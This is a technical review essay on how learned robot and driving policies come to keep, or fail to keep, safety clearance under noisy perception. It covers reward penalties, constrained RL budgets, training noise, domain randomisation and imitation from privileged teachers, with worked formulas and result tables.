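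Even in a simulator with perfect sensing, the agent's own experimentation often remains a source of error. The standard textbook by Sutton and Barto gives a small example of this in the section *Q-learning*. An agent walks across a grid from a start square to a goal square, with a cliff along the direct route between them. It loses 1 point for each step and 100 points for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. The shortest path runs along the cliff's edge.

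While it learns, the agent picks a random direction on 10% of its steps so that it keeps trying alternatives. One of the four directions leads over the cliff, so 2.5% of its steps along the edge end in a fall. This risk takes away an average of about 2.5 points per square, and if the cliff is ten squares long, the agent falls on about 22% of attempts to cross. If it walks one row further back, it loses 2 points for the two extra steps, but it falls only if it slips toward the cliff twice in a row.

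Whether the agent learns to step back depends on the algorithm. Both SARSA and Q-learning estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target:

$$\text{SARSA: } R + Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Q-learning: } R + \max_{a} Q(s',a)$$

Here $R$ is the reward just received and $s'$ is the next square. SARSA uses $a'$, the action the agent takes next, even if it is a random one. The falls therefore lower its estimates for squares along the edge, and it learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid. Q-learning uses the best available next action, as if the agent would never act randomly again. It learns the path along the edge, keeps falling off during training, and collects less reward than SARSA.

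SARSA learns a margin because the risk of falling is real, but that risk comes from the agent's own random moves. According to the textbook, both algorithms settle on the path along the edge if the share of random moves gradually shrinks to zero. With the ten-square cliff, keeping a row of clearance loses 2 points of reward, which is more than it saves by preventing falls once random moves make up less than about 0.8% of steps. If a designer instead ends the learning at 10% and then switches the random moves off, the agent keeps the safer path even though the risk it guarded against is gone.

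Learning a margin through random moves could damage a real machine. García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this kind of exploration can make a helicopter crash constantly. They start from a safe controller's demonstrations and add small random changes, so the agent's slips stay small. The cliff example suggests that smaller slips also give the agent less reason to learn a margin.

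### A margin written into the reward

Designers can also ask for clearance directly by penalising the agent for coming close to obstacles. In the clearest test of this, such a penalty raised the clearance of Hao's simulated arm from 9.6 to 47.9 mm. Hao trained each version 30 times from different random starting points and tested it on pillars thicker than those in training. The table gives the share of episodes in which the arm reached its goal without a collision.

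| Pillar radius | Collision penalty only | With proximity penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mm (as in training) | 92.5% | 94.3% |
| 35 mm | 69.3% | 94.3% |
| 40 mm | 32.9% | 94.3% |
| 45 mm | 22.8% | 94.3% |
| 50 mm | 17.2% | 93.5% |
| 55 mm | 9.5% | 89.4% |

The two versions are statistically indistinguishable at the training radius, so a test on familiar pillars would not have shown that one of them had almost no margin.

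Without a proximity penalty, the arm still kept a small clearance of 9.6 mm. The pillars' random drift, which gives the arm some error to guard against, and the arm's own exploratory movements may each contribute to this clearance, but Hao's experiments do not separate their effects. The clearance was similar under two other learning algorithms, at 7.8 mm with SAC and 8.3 mm with TD3.

The penalty for collisions in this task was very small. The arm earned 5 points for reaching the goal, and lost 0.05 for each step and 0.2 for each step inside a pillar. The simulated pillars were not solid, and the arm moved about 49 mm per step, so it could pass through a 60 mm pillar in a step or two and lose less than half a point. Hao chose this arrangement because, in early trials where a collision ended the episode, the version without the proximity penalty collided every time and learned nothing useful.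 Hao acknowledges that the steep decline in the table partly reflects the small collision penalty.

Raising the collision penalty did not solve the problem. When it was 25 times larger, only one run in ten still succeeded at least half the time with the thickest pillars. When it was 50 times larger, two in ten did, compared with all 30 runs that had the proximity penalty. The weak average effect is expected from the logarithm in the margin formula, but the formula does not explain why a few runs learned a wide margin and most did not. Hao tested no higher collision penalties, so a much larger one might still work.

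The proximity penalty works differently. It is zero at 80 mm from the surface and rises with the square of the distance by which the arm comes closer. In a simplified version with one pass and no collisions, the agent minimises

$$c\,m + k\left(1 - \frac{m}{d}\right)^2,$$

where $d$ is the width of the penalised band and $k$ is the penalty's weight. If the detour is cheap enough to be worth making, the best margin is $m^* = d - c\,d^2/(2k)$. The sensor error $\sigma$ does not appear in it. Adding random error to the pillar's position would not change that, as long as the arm stays within the band, because the error raises the average penalty by the same amount, $k\sigma^2/d^2$, at every distance. The agent has no reason to move further away when the error grows.

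Hao calls the learned margin a fixed buffer. Hao changed the designer's settings one at a time, with ten runs for each, and showed that the buffer's size depends on them.

| Width of band | Penalty weight | Clearance | Path length | Success at 55 mm radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 mm | 1.5 | 25.3 mm | 0.522 m | 53.2% |
| 60 mm | 1.5 | 36.8 mm | 0.528 m | 81.8% |
| 80 mm | 1.5 | 46.5 mm | 0.581 m | 89.8% |
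| 100 mm | 1.5 | 56.5 mm | 0.600 m | 84.2% |
| 80 mm | 0.75 | 25.0 mm | 0.515 m | 51.8% |
| 80 mm | 3.0 | 67.8 mm | 0.764 m | 54.4% |

When the penalty was too strong (last row), collisions almost disappeared, but three of the ten runs never learned to reach the goal. Even at the standard setting, the arm failed to reach 5.7% of goals at the training radius, mostly those at the far edge of the target area, and Hao did not establish why. Besides producing a margin, the proximity penalty made collisions end much sooner in training, after a median of 15,000 steps compared with 127,500.

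Better perception did not produce a safety margin when the reward did too little to encourage one. Hao trained 20 further runs of each version, with and without the proximity penalty, adding the pillars' positions and the distance to their surfaces to the inputs. Without the proximity penalty, the arm still collided in 13.5% of episodes at the training radius and 83.1% at the largest, which is not significantly different from its results without these inputs. With the proximity penalty, it collided in at most 1.2%. Hao suggests, but did not test, that the penalty for colliding was too small to make a detour worthwhile.

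These results come from one simulated task in which the pillars' nominal positions never changed and only the tip of the arm could collide. Hao also did not vary the pillars' radius during training. Varying it might have taught the arm a wider margin without any proximity penalty.

Designers can get a similar buffer by changing the simulated world instead of the reward. *MonoRace* (2026), on a racing drone that flies through square gates, varied the size of the gate openings in training and shrank two of them to 0.45 m for one policy. A policy that skims the edge of a small practice gate will clear the edge of a larger real one by half the difference in their widths, so this margin is also fixed.

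### Why a limit on expected cost does not prescribe clearance

Constrained reinforcement learning relieves the designer of having to guess a collision price. The designer counts unsafe events as a cost, separate from the reward, and sets a budget $d$ for the expected cost of an episode. The algorithm then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward $J_R$ whose expected cost $J_C$ stays within the budget. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the usual way of doing this:

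$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ sets the penalty for a collision. It rises during training while the average cost is above the limit and falls when the cost is below it.

For the robot arm, this looks like an improvement. If the budget caps the probability of a collision and the sensor error has a constant size, the smallest permitted margin is $\beta\sigma$, with $\beta$ set by the budget. An arm trained at an error of 5 cm would keep the 17.3 cm that a structural engineer would ask for, compared with 14.8 cm under a fixed collision penalty.

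The advantage disappears when conditions vary within training, because the budget applies to the average. Suppose half the passes have a clear view, with an error of 1 cm, and half have a poor view, with an error of 5 cm. The agent can tell which is which, and the budget allows collisions on 0.09% of passes overall. The agent earns the most reward within that budget by keeping 3.5 cm in the clear passes and 14.8 cm in the poor ones, the same margins that a fixed penalty of 1,000 points produced. It stays within budget but collides almost six times as often when its view is poor.

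If training contains no error, a path that grazes the pillar has zero cost and satisfies any budget. The usual definitions of cost don't prevent this. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the cost of a hazard is either a fixed charge on collision or an amount that grows with how far the agent has entered the hazard. Both are zero outside the hazard, so a clearance of a millimetre counts the same as one of a metre. Hao makes this point about constrained methods generally but did not test any.

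A violation budget lets an agent commit violations up to a limit. In the simulated tasks that Tetteh and Fleming studied, an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps and the budget is 25 violations, which the agent can commit wherever they earn the most reward. The number of violations can also vary widely between episodes. A policy with no violations in 90 episodes and 100 in each of the other ten averages 10 per episode, well within the budget.

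When Tetteh and Fleming evaluated five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks, even the mean cost exceeded the budget in eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task they report. The exception averaged 19 violations but did little of the task, with a return of 2.9, compared with about 25 for three other algorithms. In its worst tenth of episodes, the tail that conditional value at risk measures, it still averaged 139 violations.

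One response is to check the cost of each action as well as the total. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits each action's cost to a threshold that depends on the remaining budget, the time left and the context. This prevents an agent from using its whole budget on a single reckless action. But if the cost is zero until contact, a near miss still passes the check.

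A designer who wants clearance has to include it in the cost function. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) does so for a drone, with a cost that rises smoothly as the drone approaches an obstacle and levels off deep inside one. The method also gives the most weight to the highest-cost moments of a flight instead of simply adding up the costs. One parameter controls how quickly the cost fades with distance. If that parameter stays fixed, the method has the same limitation as Hao's 80 mm band, because a given clearance will have the same cost whether the drone's view is sharp or blurred.

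## What noisy perception in training adds

An agent that trains with exact positions has no sensor error to guard against. Designers can introduce error during training by adding random noise to measured positions, deleting objects from view or shifting a walking robot's map of the ground. The simulator still scores collisions against the true state, so an agent that passes too close to an obstacle's apparent position sometimes hits the obstacle, loses reward and learns to keep further away.

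### One margin for every condition

Take again the robot arm that has a clear view, with a sensor error of 1 cm, on half its passes and a poor view, with an error of 5 cm, on the other half. At 1,000 points for a collision and 1 point per centimetre of detour, it did best with margins of 3.5 and 14.8 cm because it could tell the two apart. Now suppose the policy has no memory and receives only the current reading, which looks the same whether the error is small or large. It has to use one margin $m$ for every pass, and the expected loss is

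$$L(m) = m + 1000\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\Phi(-m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Phi(-m/5)\right].$$

An arm that can't tell clear passes from poor ones does best with a single margin of 13.6 cm. That is almost four times as wide as clear passes need, yet the arm still collides in 0.33% of poor passes, compared with 0.15% for an arm that can tell them apart. Its average loss per pass is also higher, at 15.2 points compared with 10.0.

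The compromise also depends on how common the poor passes are. If they make up only 1% of training, the best single margin falls to 3.7 cm, and the arm hits the pillar on 23% of the poor passes. Training still favors that margin because rare faults barely affect the average reward. A designer who copies the true frequency of sensor faults into the simulator may therefore get little protection from them. Exaggerating the frequency makes the margin unnecessarily wide the rest of the time.

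Noise can also teach a policy to respond less to its sensor, which is different from keeping a wider margin. Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, measured this in simulated robot arms that learned from human demonstrations to pick up a can or fit a square nut. Training added fresh random error to the object's position at every time step. The policies learned to use a second clue, the arm's own position, because the demonstrators had steered the arm towards the object. The weight they gave the sensor reading was close to

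$$\alpha = \frac{V}{V + s^2},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the reading's error and $V$ is the error variance of the policy's guess from the arm's position. With a reading error of 12 mm, one type of policy gave the reading a weight of 0.23 in the nut task, which implies a guess accurate to about 6.5 mm. Once Malili had measured $V$ at one noise level, the formula predicted the weights at other levels with an average error of 0.025 in ten tests.

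This protection weakened when the policy moved the arm itself and the reading was wrong by a constant amount. The wrong reading pulled the arm towards the wrong place, and the arm's position then seemed to confirm the reading. In all 15 policies that qualified for this test, the arm's aim shifted by more than $\alpha$ would suggest, and eight followed the false position fully. Policies that gave the reading less weight tended to complete the task less often.

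Training noise can also include constant errors. *Watch Your Step* (2026), a paper on humanoid walking, shifts the robot's height map by up to 5 cm for a whole episode and adds a separate error of up to 10 cm to each sampled point, so that the policy does not rely too heavily on the map.

### Cars that vanish from view

In a driving experiment, Grabowsky and colleagues compared a policy that learns a single compromise with one that receives a signal about its current perception. They used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The car receives an overhead picture of 4 by 25 pixels and readings such as its own speed. It can only accelerate or brake, and it has no memory of earlier pictures. Two vehicles ahead of it slow down periodically.

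The simulator corrupts the picture by erasing the nearest vehicle ahead, both vehicles ahead, the vehicle behind, or all of them. In mixed runs, it picks a new condition every 50 to 400 time steps, and that condition may be an accurate picture. One agent trained on accurate pictures, a second on mixed runs, and a third on mixed runs with a flag that identified the current fault. The table shows each agent's average distance to the vehicle ahead and the share of runs in which it completed the 150 m.

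| Vehicles missing from view | Accurate training | Faulty training | Faulty training with flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 m, 85% | 29.2 m, 70% | 24.4 m, 60% |
| Nearest ahead | 24.9 m, 0% | 31.7 m, 3% | 30.5 m, 0% |
| Both ahead | 24.8 m, 0% | 32.4 m, 10% | 28.7 m, 2% |
| All | 24.9 m, 0% | 109.9 m, 2% | 77.6 m, 0% |
| Mixed | 22.7 m, 0% | 38.4 m, 58% | 29.4 m, 33% |

When a vehicle ahead was missing from its picture, the agent trained on accurate pictures braked on 15 to 17% of its steps, compared with 57% when it could see everything. It crashed after about 44 m. Its average distance of 25 m is misleading because it comes from short runs that ended in a collision.

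Training with faulty perception made the second agent more defensive. It kept a longer average distance than the first agent in every condition, although the difference was within the normal spread between runs when perception was faultless. When one or both vehicles ahead were missing from its perception throughout a run, it travelled about 100 m, more than twice as far as the first agent, but still rarely finished. It finished more than half of the mixed runs, in which the missing vehicles reappeared from time to time.

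The second agent braked on 95% of its steps when all other vehicles were missing from its input, even without a flag. The absence of traffic was probably a clue, because the runs always began with traffic nearby. Even a policy without memory can react to a fault that is visible in its current input.

The flag made the margin more responsive to missing information. The third agent's average distance rose from 24.4 m with perfect perception to 30.5 m when the nearest vehicle was missing from its perception, while the second agent's rose only from 29.2 to 31.7 m. But the third agent kept slightly less distance when both vehicles ahead were missing than when only one was.

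In mixed runs, the agent with the flag drove about a third faster than the agent without it and braked on 57% of its steps instead of 70%, but its completion rate was 25 percentage points lower. It also earned about 16% less reward, so the higher speed wasn't a worthwhile tradeoff by that measure. Extra information can't make the best possible policy worse, since that policy could ignore the flag and drive like the agent without it. The more likely explanation is that training failed to find a good way to use the flag. Grabowsky and colleagues kept only one policy per training condition, the best of three candidates, so another training run could change the ranking.

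The reward also gave the agents little reason to be careful. They earned three to five points for each metre of progress, depending on how early the car covered it, and 100 for completing the route. They lost 50 points for either crashing or running out of time. A car that crashed halfway therefore scored at least 225 points more than one that never moved. Knox and colleagues found the same ordering in most of the rewards they examined.

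The flag was always right, but a real perception system would have to estimate its own reliability and would sometimes be wrong. The experiment covered one straight road without steering. Even with accurate perception, the agents drove differently from people. Three human drivers in the same simulator followed at distances of 5 to 12 m.

### Inferring sensor quality from recent history

A real robot has no perfect flag for a bad sensor, but it can infer the problem from recent experience. If its feet keep landing 10 cm lower than its map predicted, the map is probably wrong. A recurrent network can use this evidence because it carries a summary of past observations from one step to the next. Engineers call such a network a belief encoder when they train its summary to capture the parts of the true state that the robot can't observe directly.

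A well-known example comes from *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022), in which Miki, Lee and colleagues trained a policy for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. They first trained a privileged teacher, a policy that receives the exact terrain, ground friction and other information available only in simulation. They then trained a student to copy the teacher's actions and reconstruct the true terrain, using a noisy height map and the robot's joint and body sensors.

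The simulator gave the student a normal map 60% of the time, a map with large offsets 30% of the time, and a map so noisy that it was useless 10% of the time. The student combined its sources through a learned gate, which in simplified notation is

$$b_t = h(z_t) + a_t \odot l_t.$$

Here $z_t$ is the running summary, $h$ is a small network, and $l_t$ holds the features extracted from the current map. The gate $a_t$, computed from the summary, is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, each of which multiplies one map feature. When the gate is close to zero, the map has little influence and the robot walks mainly by feel.

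The belief encoder worked well on the physical robot. When ANYmal stepped on a foam block that looked solid, the network lowered its estimate of the ground's height on contact and kept the correction after the foot lifted. With its sensors covered, the robot bumped into the first stair, adjusted its gait and climbed the rest. It walked at 1.2 m/s on flat ground, twice as fast as an earlier controller without vision, and completed a 2.2 km mountain hike without falling. In simulation, a version without memory failed to reconstruct the hidden information.

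These results show that the policy can learn which source to rely on, but not that it keeps a wider margin when none is reliable. Miki and colleagues write that the policy uses uncertainty "only implicitly to estimate the terrain". If the map does not show the drop at a cliff edge, the policy acts as if the ground continues, and the robot may step off. They suggest that an explicit estimate of uncertainty could make the policy more careful, for example by having the robot probe the ground with a foot. The teacher had no need to demonstrate such probing because its terrain data always showed the edge.

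Part of ANYmal's tolerance for bad maps may come from a fixed buffer. The policy adjusts a standard stepping motion that lifts each foot 20 cm regardless of how reliable the map is.

Walking robots can be cautious about hazards they detect. ANYmal hesitated in front of steps higher than 32 cm, and the humanoid in *Loco-Loco-RL* (2026) often slowed down or moved away from ledges, sometimes ignoring its speed command. But a robot can learn this caution about terrain without estimating how reliable its map is.

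*VB-Com* (Ren, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests this more directly by measuring a simulated humanoid's speed as its height map gets noisier. The robot crosses gaps and hurdles and avoids obstacles. At 100% noise, the map contains no useful information.

| Policy | Map noise | Speed | Steps in collision | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With map, little training noise | 0% | 0.73 m/s | 1.4% | 74% |
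| With map, little training noise | 70% | 0.73 m/s | 6.1% | 55% |
| With map, little training noise | 100% | 0.70 m/s | 6.9% | 49% |
| With map, trained on the test noise | 100% | 0.76 m/s | 3.5% | 81% |
| Without map | Any | 0.70 m/s | 2.6% | 84% |
| Switches between policies | 0% | 0.71 m/s | 1.5% | 84% |
| Switches between policies | 100% | 0.72 m/s | 2.6% | 85% |

Training on the noise made the robot much more successful but did not slow it down. The robot learned to make contact with obstacles and then react, much like the policy without a map. The switching system also relies on contact. It uses the robot's body sensors to predict each policy's future reward, and drops the map-based policy when those predictions fall, typically after a collision.

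The reward explains part of this, because it was higher when the robot matched a commanded speed. Slowing down when the map was poor would have reduced the reward, even though it can provide a useful safety margin. *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (2026) found that the performance gap between camera-based drone policies and policies with exact information grew as the speed limit rose, probably because faster flight left less time to correct errors.

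### Giving the policy an uncertainty estimate

A designer can also estimate the map's reliability separately and pass it to the policy. Zhang, Klemm and colleagues (2026) report in *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* that policies trained with heavily randomised map noise become robust and conservative, but tend to struggle where they need high agility or precise footholds. Their system predicts each map cell's height and the uncertainty of that height, and the walking policy receives both. During training, they insert random heights marked as highly uncertain so that the policy can learn what the uncertainty values mean.

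If a camera can't see behind a rock, a network's repeated predictions of the ground there are not independent. Combining them as if they were would make the map look more certain without making it more accurate. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep either the old or the new prediction for each map cell, with a probability that depends on the relative uncertainties of the two, so repeated predictions of a hidden spot don't reduce its stated uncertainty.

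The uncertainty input lets the policy adapt its margin, but the reward still determines whether doing so is worthwhile. Zhang and colleagues set most penalties, including those for stumbling and slipping, one to two orders of magnitude below the rewards for reaching the goal. *Task-Conditioned Uncertainty Costmaps for Legged Locomotion* (2026) moves the decision from the walking policy to a separate planner, which adds a penalty wherever a network is unsure of the robot's future footholds. The designer can then set the penalty for uncertainty directly.

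A policy can also respond to uncertainty by gathering more information, if its actions allow it. In *Risk-Aware Decision Policies for Agents Under Noisy Perception*, Szczecina (2026) simulated foragers that had to distinguish food from predators. Foragers that always acted on the likelier label survived for about 650 of 750 time steps when 20% of labels were wrong, but only about 200 when half were wrong. Foragers that could spend energy on a second, more accurate look survived longest at every noise level, although more of them starved as noise increased. Szczecina wrote these rules by hand, so the experiment doesn't show that a policy would learn to take a second look through training.

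### Randomising the simulator's physics

Adding sensor noise does not change the simulation's friction, weights or motor delays, which may still differ from those of the real robot. Sanghvi (2022) notes in *Recent Approaches for Perceptive Legged Locomotion* that these differences can make a policy trained in simulation unstable on hardware. Domain randomisation addresses this by varying such properties between training episodes. Miki and colleagues varied the masses of the robot's body and legs and occasionally made the ground slippery. Zhang and colleagues varied the payload, friction and motor delays.

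Randomisation trains the policy on a range of conditions chosen by the designer, and that range can determine the policy's margin. Suppose the pillar's surface is between 0 and 25 mm closer to the arm than expected, with every distance equally likely and no other error. Each extra centimetre of margin, up to 25 mm, prevents a collision on 40% of passes, which saves 400 points for 1 point of detour. The best margin is therefore exactly 25 mm, and a policy that keeps this margin will always hit a pillar that is 30 mm closer than expected.

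Memory lets a policy adapt within that range. *Locomotion with Online Awareness of Dynamics for Precision Footholds* (2026) describes RMA, a method that infers a compact description of the robot's current dynamics from its recent observations and actions. The policy can then adjust to a heavy load without calculating the load's weight.

Meta-learning trains agents directly for this kind of adaptation. The agent faces many tasks that differ in some hidden property and uses its memory to work out which task it is in. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) explains why this should lead to nearly Bayesian behaviour. Training minimises the average loss over all the tasks, and the strategy with the lowest average loss is the one that updates its beliefs correctly and acts on them. For example, if a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the best estimate of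 that chance after three heads in three flips is 4/5. A network trained on enough such coins should approach that answer without anyone programming Bayes' rule into it.

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested this on prediction problems and on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. The trained agents behaved much like the Bayes-optimal ones, and their internal computations were similar enough for one kind of agent to approximately simulate the other.

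This is good evidence that training can produce sound beliefs, at least in small tasks where researchers can calculate the right answer. But the beliefs are sound only for the mix of tasks used in training. If most coins in the real world are fair, an estimate of 4/5 after three heads is too high. And a Bayes-optimal agent maximises expected reward, so it accepts more collisions as its uncertainty grows, as the robot arm did. *Beyond Bayes-Optimality* (Grau-Moya et al., 2022) changed the training procedure to produce agents that are sensitive to risk, or to ambiguity about which task they face.

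### When the noise is right but the model is wrong

Control theory gives a clear reason not to rely on optimality alone. In linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, a controller estimates the state of a system from noisy readings and then chooses the best action for that estimate. This controller is optimal if the system is linear, the noise is Gaussian and the cost is quadratic. Without sensor noise, the corresponding optimal controller keeps the system stable when its motor is anywhere from just over half as strong as assumed to many times stronger.

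Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators*, showed that this guarantee disappears once the controller has to estimate the state. The paper's abstract reads, in full, "There are none." Doyle's example is an unstable system with two state variables, and its controller fails if the motor is stronger than modelled by more than a fraction

$$\frac{1}{f(q)\,f(w)}, \qquad f(x) = 2 + \sqrt{4 + x}.$$

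The design parameter $q$ is the penalty for straying from the target relative to the penalty for using the motor, and $w$ is the strength of random disturbances relative to sensor noise. If both are 60, the system becomes unstable when the motor is more than 1% stronger than modelled. If both are 10,000, the limit is about 0.01%. A heavier penalty for straying therefore leaves less room for model error, although it might look like a cautious choice.

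A learned policy can have the same weakness if its simulator reproduces the sensor noise accurately but always uses the same motor strength, because no training episode would reveal the problem. Varying the motor's strength by a few percent during training would expose a controller as fragile as Doyle's, since it would lose control in many episodes and earn less reward than a more tolerant one. Doyle's system is a constructed example, so it doesn't indicate how common such fragility is in trained policies.

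## What imitation passes on from the demonstrator

Imitation learning doesn't penalize a policy for collisions during training. The loss measures how far the policy's actions differ from the demonstrator's, so the policy learns a margin that suits the demonstrator's senses. If a robot arm with a sensor error of 5 cm copies the 3.5 cm margin that suited an error of 1 cm, it will hit the pillar on 24% of passes.

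Designers often deliberately train a student policy to copy a privileged teacher, which has information the student lacks, as Miki and colleagues did for ANYmal. Such a teacher learns quickly because it has no images to process. Human demonstrators can be privileged too, since someone who steers a robot arm while standing beside it can see things the arm's cameras miss.

### How averaging steers into an obstacle

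Suppose a delivery cart 40 cm wide drives down the middle of a corridor. Ahead is a crate 80 cm wide, with its centre 30 cm to the left or right of the corridor's midline, equally often. The teacher knows the crate's exact position and swerves 50 cm towards the free side, which leaves 20 cm of clearance. The student's dim camera image shows a crate but not which side it is on.

If the student outputs a single swerve $a$, positive to the right, squared-error training minimises

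$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a-50)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(a+50)^2 = a^2 + 2500.$$

The minimum is at $a = 0$, so the student averages two safe swerves and drives straight into the crate. It stays at full speed because the teacher never had a reason to slow down. The student should brake until the camera shows which side is free, but no demonstration includes this behavior.

A partly informative image causes a milder version of the same failure. If the crate is on the left with probability $p$, the best output is $50(2p-1)$ cm. At $p = 0.9$, the swerve shrinks to 40 cm and the clearance halves to 10 cm, even when the crate is on the more likely side. At $p = 0.8$, the cart scrapes the crate. The student's margin shrinks as its uncertainty grows, which is the opposite of what an adaptive margin should do.

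A student that can represent both actions avoids averaging them. It might assign probabilities to a set of possible movements, or generate a different movement each time from random noise. In the corridor it would swerve left half the time and right half the time, so it would hit the crate on half its runs instead of all of them, but it still wouldn't brake.

The reason is general. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, proved that a student with enough capacity, trained to match the teacher's action probabilities, learns

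$$\pi_{\text{student}}(a \mid o) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a \mid s) \,\big|\, o\bigr],$$

where $s$ is the full state and $o$ is the part of it that the student observes. The student averages the teacher's behaviour over every state that would look the same to it. If the teacher brakes in none of those states, the student's probability of braking is zero.

Huang and Gao (2026), in *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking*, may have run into the averaging problem. They trained a simulated rover to copy a planner that had exact hazard positions. Early versions that were trained to predict a single path by minimising absolute error did poorly, and Huang and Gao suggest that similar camera views may have required different paths. They switched to a network that chooses among several hundred learned path shapes and then refines the choice.

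### The imitation gap

Weihs and colleagues use the term "imitation gap" for the difference between the teacher's policy and the one its student learns. In one of their examples, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end. The teacher knows which end, while the student sees only nearby cells. The student's best plan is to walk to either end and turn round if the goal isn't there. But the teacher goes left in half the episodes and right in the other half, so the student learns to pick a random direction at every step until it sees an end. With ends ten cells away and a view of one cell, the best plan takes 19 steps on average and the imitator takes 91.

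Another of their examples involves a safe option that the teacher never needs. An agent faces several doors. The first gives 1 point but requires a code, which the agent can learn by trial and error. One of the others gives 2 points and the rest take away 2, and the winning door changes from episode to episode. The teacher always knows the winning door and opens it. The student learns to pick among the risky doors at random, which loses an average of 0.67 points when there are four doors in all.

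As a remedy, Weihs and colleagues train a second copy of the student purely by imitation and check how well it reproduces the teacher's actions. The student imitates the teacher where the copy does well and learns from reward where it does badly. On the doors task this method scored 1, the best possible without knowing the winning door, while the best imitation-only method scored −0.59 and pure reinforcement learning scored 0. The method needs a reward function, so in a driving or robot task the student's safety margin would again depend on the penalty for a collision.

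A policy can still learn well from a teacher that has information it lacks. Huang and Gao cite SPOC, a navigation policy that learned from a planner with access to the shortest path and outperformed a policy whose expert saw only what the student could see. A student can sometimes combine skills from separate demonstrations into behaviour the teacher never showed. The teacher's extra information probably causes the most trouble where the demonstrations don't include the right response to uncertainty, such as braking.

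Language models have the same problem when they learn from a copy of themselves that has been given the answer. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) looked at unfinished solutions that were heading for a wrong answer. A small model recovered the correct answer in 77% of cases when it was shown the reference solution and 37% when it wasn't. The student can't match behaviour that depends on the hidden solution, so it can at best match the teacher's average behaviour. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this kind of training, notes that a teacher that already has the answer "stops hesitating", and reports that privileged information lowered scores by up to 17% in models trained to reason at length.

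### Training a teacher that its student can follow

Messikommer, Xing and colleagues changed the teacher instead of repairing the student. In *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024), the teacher earns the task reward but pays a penalty wherever the student would act differently:

$$\tilde{J}(\pi_T) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,r(s,a) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi_T(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi_S(\cdot \mid s)\bigr)\bigr]$$

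The expectation runs over the states and actions that the teacher $\pi_T$ produces, and $\pi_S$ is the student. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. In the drone and robot-arm tasks, both policies choose actions from bell curves with means $\mu_T$ and $\mu_S$ and a shared covariance $\Sigma$, so up to a constant the penalty is

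$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_T - \mu_S)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\mu_T - \mu_S).$$

A given disagreement costs more when the teacher's actions vary little, that is, when the teacher is confident about something the student can't reproduce.

The penalty is part of the reward, where it steers the teacher away from situations in which the student could not choose actions reliably. It is also part of the network update, where it pulls the teacher's actions towards the student's in the situations that remain. Computing the student's action at every step would require rendering a camera image each time, so Messikommer and colleagues trained a third network to predict that action from the teacher's inputs and rendered images for only some of the simulated environments. The teacher and student also share the final layer, which turns internal features into actions.

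The first test of the method used a grid where a maze of lava lies between the start and the goal. The teacher can tell the safe path from the lava, but the student sees both only as occupied cells. An ordinary teacher walks through the maze, and students that copied it failed, whether they were trained by behaviour cloning, which uses the teacher's recorded actions, or by DAgger, which also collects the teacher's advice in situations the student reaches by itself. The penalised teacher gave up the small bonuses for walking along the path and went round the maze. Its student reached the goal in every test run.

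In the drone task, a quadrotor had to hold a commanded velocity among four pillars, each 1.5 m in radius. Each teacher received its position relative to every pillar, while the student had a forward camera with a limited field of view. Every teacher succeeded in over 98% of flights. The table gives the student's success rate, the angle between the camera and the direction of flight, and the number of pillars that came into view.

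| How the student learned | Success rate | Camera angle | Pillars in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.05 | 75.5° | 1.92 |
| DAgger | 0.08 | 78.6° | 2.42 |
| Shared action layer, teacher not penalised | 0.38 | 63.2° | 2.61 |
| Shared action layer, teacher penalised | 0.46 | 32.2° | 3.51 |

Most of the improvement over DAgger was already present without the penalty. Adding the penalty contributed 0.08, less than the standard deviation of 0.11 across the three training runs without it. Even the best student failed more than half its flights. The penalty had a much larger effect on camera angle. The task reward did not reward the drone for looking where it was going, but the penalised teacher learned to do so because its student could then see the pillars and predict the teacher's actions.

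In a third task, a robot arm opened a drawer in front of a nearby camera. All the teachers succeeded every time, but an ordinary teacher's arm blocked the camera's view of the handle. According to the paper's results table, students succeeded in 16% of trials with behaviour cloning, 34% with DAgger, 61% with the shared layer alone and 88% with the penalised teacher. The paper's text gives different figures but ranks the methods in the same order. One penalised teacher learned to grip the handle from above, and another lowered the arm's first two links to keep the handle visible.

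### Looking instead of keeping away

The drone and the arm became more reliable partly by improving what the student could see. None of the reported figures measures clearance, so they don't show whether the drone also kept further from the pillars. Seeking information is an alternative to keeping a wider margin, and the pillar example can be used to estimate when it is worthwhile. The arm loses about 16.3 points per pass to the detour and remaining collisions when the sensor error is 5 cm, and 3.7 points when it is 1 cm. A glance that reduces the error from 5 cm to 1 cm is therefore worthwhile if its penalty is less than about 12.6 points, the same as for a 12.6 cm detour.

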